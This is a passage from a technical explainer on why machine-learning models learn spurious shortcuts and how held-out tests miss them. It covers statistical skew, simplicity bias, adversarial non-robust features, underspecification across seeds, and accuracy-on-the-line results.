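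A majority example now scores 0.5η + 2 × 0.8η = 2.1η. A minority example scores 0.5η − 1.6η = −1.1η, so the classifier gets it wrong, even though a weight on the intended feature alone would classify every example correctly. The spurious feature got more weight because its values are twice as large and it still matched the label most of the time. If its values were +y and −y, the first step would produce weights of 0.5η and 0.4η, and a minority example would score 0.1η.

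The table follows the calculation with η = 1. The last two rows use an approximation for large t.

| Steps | Intended weight | Spurious weight | Majority score | Minority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 2.5 | −0.9 |
| 9 | 1.52 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 0.55 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 0.55 | 14.4 | 12.2 |

Training corrects the errors because misclassified examples have a greater effect on the next step. After the first step, each minority example has about seven times the effect of a majority example. By the fourth step, the minority's combined effect on the spurious weight exceeds the majority's, and the weight begins to fall. After nine steps, the model classifies every training example correctly.

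However, the spurious weight settles at ln(9)/4, or about 0.55, where the two groups' effects cancel, instead of falling to zero. Its influence declines only because the intended weight keeps growing logarithmically. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the ratio of the spurious weight to the intended one only about halves, from 0.086 to 0.041. Testing on examples from the source would not reveal this, because the classifier now gets all four points right. But after 1,000 steps, it would still misclassify an example whose spurious feature was −12y.

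Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect of unequal group sizes a *statistical skew*. For any easy task without a geometric skew, they prove that the ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the intended feature's shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. The ratio shrinks more slowly when the majority is larger. If the majority's share is p, the upper bound on the ratio is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for equal groups, 2.2 for p = 0.9 and 4.6 for p = 0.99. They prove this for the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss late in training.

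To isolate the effect in neural networks, they duplicated some training examples, which changes how often training uses those examples but leaves the largest-margin boundary where it was. They took 30,000 MNIST images and made two versions of each, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that did not. They trained a control network on these 60,000 images and a second network on a set of 330,000, made by copying the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The second network lost more accuracy when they changed the spurious feature.

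They repeated the experiment with coloured lines on 5,000 CIFAR10 images and again found that the network trained with duplicates was less robust. The control network was not completely robust either, even though its data had neither skew. The researchers suspect another cause lies in how neural networks learn.

### Simplicity bias

One possible explanation is that training favours simple features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on colour is simple and fails only on polar bears, while a rule based on shape is more complicated but almost always right.

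Here, a feature's simplicity is the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

One of their datasets had 50 features, each enough to determine the label. One was linear and the other 49 were 5-slab features. To find out which ones a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label. The network did no better than guessing when they shuffled the linear feature, but its outputs stayed almost the same when they shuffled all 49 others.

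The same thing happened with images. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph from CIFAR10, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. The trained networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

These datasets have no minority examples, so the spurious feature never gives a wrong answer in training and neither skew is needed to explain the result. Based on the largest-margin theorem, we would expect the networks to combine several features, because that boundary would lie further from the training points than one based on the linear feature alone. Instead, the networks learned the boundary with the smaller margin. Shah and colleagues point out that the smaller margin also makes the networks vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in the input.

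The preference persisted even when it lowered accuracy on the source. In another dataset, the linear feature carried no information in 10% of examples, so a classifier that used only that feature could be at most 95% accurate. The slab features were still enough to classify every example correctly. The networks relied on the linear feature anyway, so simplicity bias can also raise the error on held-out data. Averaging several networks or training them on deliberately altered inputs did not solve the problem.

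In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. If a single direction in the input separates the classes, the network depends mainly on that direction, even if many other, more complex features are available. They also found that networks depended on only a few directions when trained on two real image datasets, one of which was Waterbirds, where the type of bird correlates with the background.

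### Gradient starvation

Once a network has learned a simple feature, the loss can prevent it from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this. In the paper's example, one feature appears in every member of a class and another appears in only some. The network learns the frequent feature first, which greatly slows its learning of the rarer one.

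With the logistic loss, an example with a score of zero has an effect of 0.5 on the next step. If a shortcut raises the score to 5, the effect falls to 0.007. The weight on the intended feature then grows about 75 times more slowly, even if that feature is just as predictive, because the shortcut has already removed most of the loss that would have driven its growth.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with points on a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. In the first arrangement, no straight line separates the two classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that depends on both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly, the horizontal coordinate alone can separate the classes, and a network trained on the shifted points ignores the vertical coordinate. Longer training, several kinds of regularisation, the Adam optimiser and a different architecture did not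 restore the curved boundary.

Gradient starvation and simplicity bias are compatible. Simplicity bias describes which feature the network ends up with. Gradient starvation explains why learning that feature early stops the network from learning the rest, but not why the network learned the simple feature first.

### Availability

A feature can be easy to learn for reasons other than a simple decision boundary. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input.

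They generated inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden features and varied each property separately. The intended feature's predictivity was always 90%. To make the spurious feature more available, they multiplied its contribution to the input by factors that reached at least 64. The two features were correlated, so even the best possible classifier would make some use of the spurious one. They therefore measured how much more a trained network depended on the spurious feature than that classifier did.

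When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the spurious feature even if it was less predictive. The bias increased with the number of layers. Linear models showed relatively little of it, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also prove that, in very wide two-layer networks, availability has this effect if the units are *ReLU* units, which output zero for any negative input, but not if they are linear. The proof relies on approximations, including an assumption that the features vary only slightly within each class.

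In images, size is a natural equivalent of availability. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours represented the two features, then made the circle larger. An 18-layer image network relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network relied on it more than the square, even when the circle was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, which may help explain why networks use them.

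### Penalties and model size

Regularisation can also create a dependence on a spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses models that predict a number from an intended feature and a correlated spurious one. It measures the dependence by replacing the intended part of a training input with an unrelated one and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero on average unless the model is trained with a ridge penalty.

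Suppose the intended and spurious features each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the target depends only on the intended feature, with a true weight of 1. With plenty of data and no penalty, linear regression gives the intended feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0. With a ridge penalty of 0.5, the weights become 0.53 and 0.25. Ridge penalizes squared weights, so two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one, and the spurious feature can partly replace the intended one because they are correlated. If we double the scale of the spurious feature, its contribution to the prediction rises from 0.25 to 0.38, because it now needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. With a penalty, how much a linear model relies on a feature can therefore depend on that feature's scale.

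The paper also proves a trade-off between the covariance and the test loss on the source, so some use of the spurious feature can improve held-out performance. A developer who chose the penalty by held-out score could select a model that depends more on the spurious feature.

The four-point dataset behaves similarly. If we add a ridge penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights, any λ above about 0.12 leaves the minority misclassified, however long training continues. A much smaller penalty has the opposite effect, and Nagarajan and colleagues recommend one against statistical skew because it speeds up the approach to the largest-margin solution. The scale of the spurious feature matters here too. Li proves that if its values are +y and −y, no ridge penalty causes errors, although the spurious weight is always positive.

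Model size is a separate factor. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied *overparameterised* models, which are larger than necessary to fit the training data perfectly. Enlarging such a model can lower its average test error but raise its error on minority groups. Whether this happens depends on the relative sizes of the groups and on how noisy the spurious feature is.

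Sagawa and colleagues explain this by models' tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. In the first version of the cow and camel example, about 100 of the 1,000 training photographs have a misleading shape, and about 50 have a misleading background. A model large enough to fit random labels can reach zero training loss by following either cue and memorising the exceptions, but following the background leaves half as many to memorise. The memorised exceptions don't help with new photographs, so the model gets those with misleading backgrounds wrong.

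This also explains why giving minority examples more weight worked poorly for the large models. The model already fits those examples, so their loss is close to zero and stays close to zero when multiplied. Removing majority examples worked better. If a developer keeps all 50 photographs with a misleading background and only 50 with a matching one, a model that relies on the background has 50 exceptions, while a model that relies on shape has about ten.

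*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* shows that some overparameterised nonlinear models behave like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if the developer never added one.

### Failure without a correlation

A model can also learn to depend on a feature uncorrelated with the label. In 2024 Tianren Zhang and colleagues called this *feature contamination*. They had trained networks to copy the internal representations of one that did well on out-of-distribution tests, but the copies did worse on those tests.

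They explain this by analyzing two-layer ReLU networks. A unit that helps to detect cows is active mostly on photographs of cows, so those photographs account for most of the changes to its weights. If many of them contain a fence, the unit also learns to respond to fences, even if photographs of camels contain fences just as often. In a linear model, the weight changes from the two classes would cancel. When fences disappear or change in the target data, the unit's output changes too.

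Nagarajan and colleagues had found a related failure in classifying cats and dogs. They tinted nearly all the training pictures blue and about one in 1,000 green, regardless of the animal. When every test picture was green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They attribute the drop to a correlation that is hard to notice by looking. Subtracting the green channel from the blue gives a normal copy of a blue-tinted picture, but a negative of a green-tinted one. A network that uses this difference is right on nearly all of the training data but may be wrong on green pictures. Accuracy fell less when 10% of the training pictures were green.

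### Where the explanations conflict

Many of these mechanisms can operate together because they apply under different conditions. A noisy intended feature affects any model that minimises risk on the source. The two skews can arise even when the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and is as simple as the shortcut. Simplicity bias requires features that differ in complexity but can occur without any minority examples.

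The theories differ on the effect of longer training. In the four-point dataset, it reduces the influence of the spurious feature. But *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) finds that a few units can come to determine a network's behaviour, and suggests that training to a very small loss may strengthen simplicity bias. The difference may come from the data, because four-point training sets contain minority examples, whose high loss pushes the spurious weight down. If the spurious feature is always right, there are no such examples. The suggestion about very small loss is a hypothesis drawn from the theory, so it is weaker evidence than a direct experiment.

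Largest-margin theory and simplicity bias also predict different results on the datasets that Shah and colleagues built. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues is about linear classifiers, so this difference does not contradict it. Some very wide nonlinear networks also converge to a largest-margin solution, but the margin is measured in a space other than the input space. A boundary can therefore have a large margin in that space and still pass close to the training images.

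The findings on linear models also look inconsistent because the two papers use different standards. Hermann and colleagues found little bias, but they compare a model with the most accurate classifier on the source, which itself uses the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues count any use of that feature as a failure, and they found clear failures.

Most of the experiments use features that researchers added or designed, such as coloured lines and slabs. Nagarajan and colleagues note that the field lacks datasets with spurious features that are both natural and measurable. Without them, researchers cannot easily tell how much each mechanism contributed to a failure like that of the pneumonia networks in Indiana.

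## From 2019: How a wrong model passes a held-out test

A held-out test detects only some wrong rules. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four groups by the tests they pass, and illustrate each group with a task of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, an object's location, size or shape alone was enough to identify it.

| Rule | Training pictures | Held-out pictures | Objects moved | Sizes randomised |
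|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Look up a stored copy of the picture | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The first rule doesn't solve the task, because moons contain white pixels too. The lookup rule overfits. Location and pixel count are shortcuts, and shape is the intended solution, though only because people expect objects to be classified that way. Held-out pictures expose the lookup rule but can't distinguish between location, pixel count and shape. Each of the other two tests exposes only the shortcut whose feature it changes. Moving the objects showed that the network had learned location, but a network that counted white pixels would have passed.

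A shortcut can pass the held-out test because it lowers the error on the source, as the background does when it is right more often than the animal's shape. A model that avoids such a shortcut gets a worse held-out score. A shortcut can also pass because it does as well as the intended rule, as when both cues are always right. A model can then avoid the shortcut without raising its error on the source.

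### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Networks respond to visible patterns, such as the background of a photograph, and also to patterns that people don't notice. The unnoticed patterns make them vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Many researchers had treated these errors as aberrations caused by overfitting or by the high dimensionality of images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the errors arise because networks use features that do predict the label on new data.

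Their definitions cover two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number, with its outputs scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

- A feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) over the source is positive.
- It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each input, so that y · f(x + δ) is as low as possible.
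- It is *useful but non-robust* if the first average is clearly positive and the second is negative.

Suppose each of 900 pixels equals 0.1y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. One pixel indicates the right class only 54% of the time, but the sum of all 900 does so 99.87% of the time. After scaling, the sum's average value toward the right class is 0.95. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.2 in the wrong direction, which is small compared with the noise, that average becomes −0.95 and the sum is wrong 99.87% of the time. A single cue that equals +1 or −1 and is right in 90% of images has an average of 0.8, and the same attack lowers it only to 0.6. ERM selects the sum because it is more accurate on the source, where there is no attacker.

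To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the visible content was no guide to the right label:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR10.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
3. Change the pixels slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the network classifies the image as a cat.
4. Label the changed image "cat" and add it to a new training set.
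5. Train a new network on this set and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the changed picture still shows a dog, so its label looks like a mistake. The researchers chose the new class at random for each image in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as labeling every dog as a cat. They also ran the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

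| Training set | CIFAR10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version is the stronger evidence. A network that learned from what people can see would call dogs cats and get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. The CIFAR10 network got 43.7% of them right, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the small changes, and the features it learned must also be present in ordinary images.

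The researchers then tried to remove the non-robust features. They took a network that had undergone *adversarial training*, which minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each example. For each original training image, they altered an unrelated image until the two produced nearly the same internal output in that network. An ordinary network trained on the altered images resisted attacks much better than one trained on the originals. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

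This account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that scored higher on ordinary test images were fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

### Features or bugs

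The relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial examples change predictive features, but not that all do. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. The attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class while keeping the other networks' loss for the right class low.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained new networks on examples like Nakkiran's. With random relabelling, these networks scored 11.3% on ordinary CIFAR10 images, compared with 62.0% for networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples. With fixed relabelling, the scores were 7.8% and 33.4%. Nakkiran's examples therefore taught the networks almost nothing about real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but point out that networks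 will remain vulnerable as long as they use any non-robust features.

Another objection is that the small changes might include faint traces of visible features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random relabelling. This explanation works less well for the version with fixed relabelling, where the strongest visible features point to the wrong class.

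*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features should count as useful, since the original experiments tested them only in supervised classification. It proposes counting a feature as useful only if it also helps under other learning methods. That standard is reasonable for a general-purpose image encoder, but a supervised classifier can pass its held-out test with features that would not help any other kind of model.

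Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples are of each kind. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' outputs. They measured how far an attack on the first network moved this average, and divided that by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the attack changed something all the networks respond to, while a value near 0 means it exploited a quirk of the first network, which they call an adversarial bug.

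The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR10. Any value below 0.10 counts as a bug. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Very small changes mostly exploited bugs, while larger ones nearly always changed shared features. Bugs were also more fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples still fooled the network, but 86% of the examples built to fool only one network went back to their correct class.

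The measure assumes that if one network uses a feature of the data, networks with different starting weights will use it too. If one network used a predictive feature that the other four had missed, the measure would count an attack on that feature as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs. The retraining results are some evidence against this problem, because the new networks should have learned something from images that carried a predictive feature. But the retraining images came from an attack designed to produce bugs, so the results don't confirm the percentages in the table.

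Non-robust features and bugs pass the held-out test for different reasons. Non-robust features raise the held-out score, so removing them can lower it. In the same experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 94.1% to 87.8%. This trade-off is not universal. Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training still produces one that is accurate but not robust. A bug contributes nothing to the held-out score because it affects inputs that the data source almost never produces. Bugs also differ between networks that perform about equally well on ordinary images.

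### Many models with the same score

Networks with equal held-out scores can also perform differently when inputs change in ways that nobody designed as an attack. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many models with nearly the same expected loss on the training distribution, even when the data and the type of model stay fixed. If these models behave differently on other data, the held-out score can't be used to choose between them, and the pipeline may return a bad model when it could have returned a good one.

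They contrast this with a *structural* failure, in which the most accurate model on the source has to use the spurious feature. Their example is surgical ink on skin lesions. A doctor may mark a mole because of something not visible in the image, such as the patient's history, so a model that ignores the ink loses information about the diagnosis.

Their first example of underspecification is a standard model of an epidemic. In a population of N people, of whom S are still susceptible and I are infected, the number infected changes at the rate

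dI/dt = β · I · S/N − I/D

Here β is the transmission rate and D is how long an infection lasts. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from the early data, but not β and D separately.

Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. That rate could come from β = 0.3 and an infection lasting D = 10 days, or from β = 1.2 and D = 1 day. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, including any held out for testing. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the equations were exactly right, but the forecast still depended on the starting value of D in the optimisation. Epidemiologists avoid this by using outside evidence, such as how long patients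 stay infectious.

The second example is a network whose first layer has random weights that never change. With enough data and units, two such networks with different random weights have the same risk on the source distribution. D'Amour and colleagues prove that a small shift of the inputs can greatly increase the risk of one, about threefold in their calculations, and leave the other's almost unchanged. The shift has to be chosen to harm that particular network, so the result shows that equally good models can have different weaknesses, but it doesn't show that ordinary shifts would expose them.

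The third example uses real genetic data. A *polygenic score* predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so researchers sort them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues used data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. All the scores performed similarly on held-out British participants. Their performance varied far more on the "non-British" group, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. Variants chosen by a popular software tool did slightly better than randomly chosen ones on the British test set, but no better on the non-British group.

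### Changing only the random seed

Because nobody can list all the neural networks that a pipeline might return, D'Amour and colleagues ran the same pipeline repeatedly with different *random seeds*. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then compared the spread of held-out scores with the spread of scores on a *stress test*, which tests behaviour that the held-out score doesn't cover.

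For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all starting from the same version, which had already been trained on a much bigger collection. The stress tests used artificially damaged ImageNet images and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

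| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the held-out set. The held-out scores gave little indication of which copies would do best on the damaged images. Although the copies had similar held-out scores, pairs of them gave different answers for an average of 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

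The spread is still small compared with the average loss of accuracy. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, and most copies were within five points of that average. Even choosing the best of the 50 copies would not have avoided most of this loss.

The medical example was a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera's 287 images than on the 3,712 ordinary test images. Smaller test sets give noisier scores, but that would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also gave probabilities that were similarly reliable for every familiar camera but clearly differed in reliability for the new one.

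Their evidence on skin disease is weaker. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier seemed to vary more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. The extra variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), and four tests would produce at least one such result about 11% of the time even if no skin type had extra variation. The researchers call the finding exploratory.

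The largest differences were in language. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI from the same pretrained starting point. On MultiNLI's held-out examples, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They also tested the copies on HANS, the set built to expose the word-overlap shortcut. On one type of question, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

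*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these copies. One group used sentence structure on HANS's word-overlap questions and did fairly well, while the other treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the two groups also occupy separate basins of low loss. Two training runs can therefore end at equally good solutions that are not small variations of each other.

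D'Amour and colleagues extended this to the first stage of training. They pretrained five copies of BERT from scratch and then trained each one 20 times for several tasks. On one task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. They also tested the models on sentences whose wording settled the answer without relying on stereotypes, and measured how closely each model's answers followed the share of women in different occupations. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models trained from the same pretrained copy tended to have similar values. More accurate models did not rely noticeably more on gender.

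### What variation between seeds can show

If a spurious feature lowers the error on the source, every successful training run should produce a model that uses it, and these models should all fail in the same way. In the first version of the cow and camel example, every run would learn the background rule. If both cues predict the label perfectly, one run might learn the background rule and another the shape rule, and only the first model would fail when the correlation reverses.

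Large stress-test differences between models with equal held-out scores are therefore evidence of a tie. Small differences don't rule one out, because training can settle a tie the same way every time, as when Shah and colleagues' networks always chose the simplest feature. The 56 points that all the ResNet-50 copies lost to pixelation could come from a structural failure, from a tie that training always settles the same way, or from the loss of useful information in the pixelated images.

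*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) finds that much of the usual variation between seeds comes from the limited size of the test set. In one experiment it describes, two sizes of BERT were each trained 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of its true risk was only 0.21. The figures for the larger model were 2.24 and 2.08 points. Its copies therefore differed in quality on the source, and a better held-out test could have distinguished them. Test-set noise could account for small differences like those in the skin study, but not for a range of 66 points between models whose held-out scores differ by 1.2.

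A more direct way to establish a tie is to find a model that scores just as well without the suspect feature. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Such a network can use the time of day, because staff order extra blood tests at unusual hours for patients who worry them. Fifteen versions of the network had similar held-out scores. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed unrelated blood tests, performance fell and the versions differed more. But in a preliminary experiment, a network trained without timestamps matched the original held-out performance, so the timestamps had been unnecessary.

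### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test, and researchers had used all three to find the shortcuts in X-rays, skin lesions and language.

A *stratified* test divides an existing test set into groups by some attribute and scores the model on each group separately, as the Warwick team did with tumours of the same grade. It needs no new data, but someone must have recorded the attribute, and a small group gives an imprecise score.

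A *shifted* test measures average performance on a different distribution. The developer can transform the original examples, as with the pixelated images, or collect new ones, as with the X-rays from Indiana. A low score shows that something went wrong, but it often doesn't identify the cause.

A *contrastive* test compares a model's answers on matched versions of the same input. For example, a tester can check whether a model rates "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", or whether adding ink to a photograph of a mole changes the model's answer. These tests can isolate one feature, and if the change shouldn't affect the answer, the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. But they only cover changes that somebody thought of making.

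A model's performance on one stress test is a poor predictor of its performance on others. Among the 100 BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues trained on MultiNLI, the ranking on HANS was almost uncorrelated with the ranking on sentences with spelling mistakes or added negations. A result may not even apply to another copy of the same model. On StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, the five pretrained copies of BERT differed by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, design and training data.

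### Ties that new seeds do not reveal

Training can pick the same kind of model every time, even when others fit the data equally well, so Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, deliberately looked for models that fit equally well. They define the *degree of underspecification* as the share of a model class in the largest set of models that all have low training and validation risk but give different answers on out-of-distribution inputs. As written, the definition requires every pair in the set to disagree on almost every such input. This is too strict for a task with two labels, because at least two of any three models must agree on each input.

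Their method uses a looser condition. It trains several models at once and penalises them for responding to the same changes in the input. A model's *input gradient* lists how much a slight change in each pixel would change its output. For every pair of models, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles.

On its own, this penalty mostly produced models that depended on different isolated pixels, so Teney and colleagues added a second penalty for responding to changes that don't occur in natural images. They used unlabelled images, including some from outside the training distribution, to estimate which changes are natural.

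They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four matched the label perfectly. In each of four test sets, only one picture still matched the label and the other three were random. Eight ordinary networks with different starting weights all learned to use only the handwritten digit. The best was 99.8% accurate on the test set where the digit matched the label and close to 50%, the level of guessing, on the other three. Comparing the eight networks would have wrongly suggested that the four pictures were not equally predictive in training.

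Eight networks trained with both penalties learned different parts of the collage. The best network for each part reached 96.5% accuracy on handwritten digits, 85.1% on house numbers, 61.1% on clothing and 62.1% on vehicles. Further training without the penalties raised these figures to 99.7%, 90.9%, 81.4% and 67.4%, about the same as for networks trained directly on each target.

The second test used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images that a model must classify as tumour or normal. The training and test images come from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues took a network that other researchers had trained, kept its internal features fixed and retrained only the final layer. With ordinary training, accuracy at the new hospitals averaged 68.4% and hardly varied between seeds. When they trained 12 final layers with both penalties, the best one averaged 81.6%. The fixed features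 already contained the information needed for the higher accuracy, but ordinary training did not use it.

The researchers found the best layer by checking its accuracy at the new hospitals, so a developer without labels from those hospitals could not count on reaching 81.6%. Accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals did not correlate with accuracy at the new ones, so it was not a reliable way to choose a model. The best model for one group of new hospitals was usually not the best for another. But labels for 1% of the new hospitals' images, fewer than 1,000, were enough to rank the models almost perfectly.

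## From 2019: Does held-out accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

On Camelyon17, held-out accuracy did not predict which model would do best at a new hospital, but on many other datasets it predicts almost perfectly how models rank elsewhere. The dispute over which result is typical began with an attempt to measure how much a decade of reuse had inflated scores on two popular test sets.

### Rebuilding two test sets

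Recht and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. The new CIFAR10 set had 2,000 images, taken from the same larger collection as the original. The new ImageNet set had 10,000, taken from Flickr uploads of a similar period. Paid students had labeled the original CIFAR10, so two graduate students on the team labeled the new images. Online workers checked the ImageNet images, as they had for the original.

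Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error can't explain this, since even at 99.99% confidence the margin for 10,000 images is at most two points.

But the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best model on the old ImageNet set came third on the new one, and AlexNet came 64th on both. A straight line described the relation well:

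- CIFAR10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 90% accuracy on the old CIFAR10 test set would therefore score about 79% on the new one, and each additional percentage point on the old set would add about 1.7 points on the new one.

This pattern is evidence against test-set reuse as the cause. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so they should have lost the most accuracy if tuning had inflated the scores, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could reproduce the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

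Neither argument is conclusive. If reuse had inflated every model's score equally, the ranking would have stayed the same. Choosing easy images raises any model's accuracy, so the reproduced scores show only that image selection could account for the drop. But methods from before the deep network era, which had less chance to benefit from reuse, also lost 11 to 12.5 points, so reuse is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

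### Accuracy on the line

Rebuilt test sets closely resemble the originals. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked whether the same regularity appears under larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to modern transformers. For each pair of source and target, they plotted every model as a dot, with held-out accuracy on the horizontal axis and target accuracy on the vertical axis.

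They stretched both axes with the *probit* transform, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a gain of one percentage point means more near the top, and the transform allows for this by spreading high accuracies further apart. Four of the CIFAR10 models that Recht and colleagues tested show the effect.

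| Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
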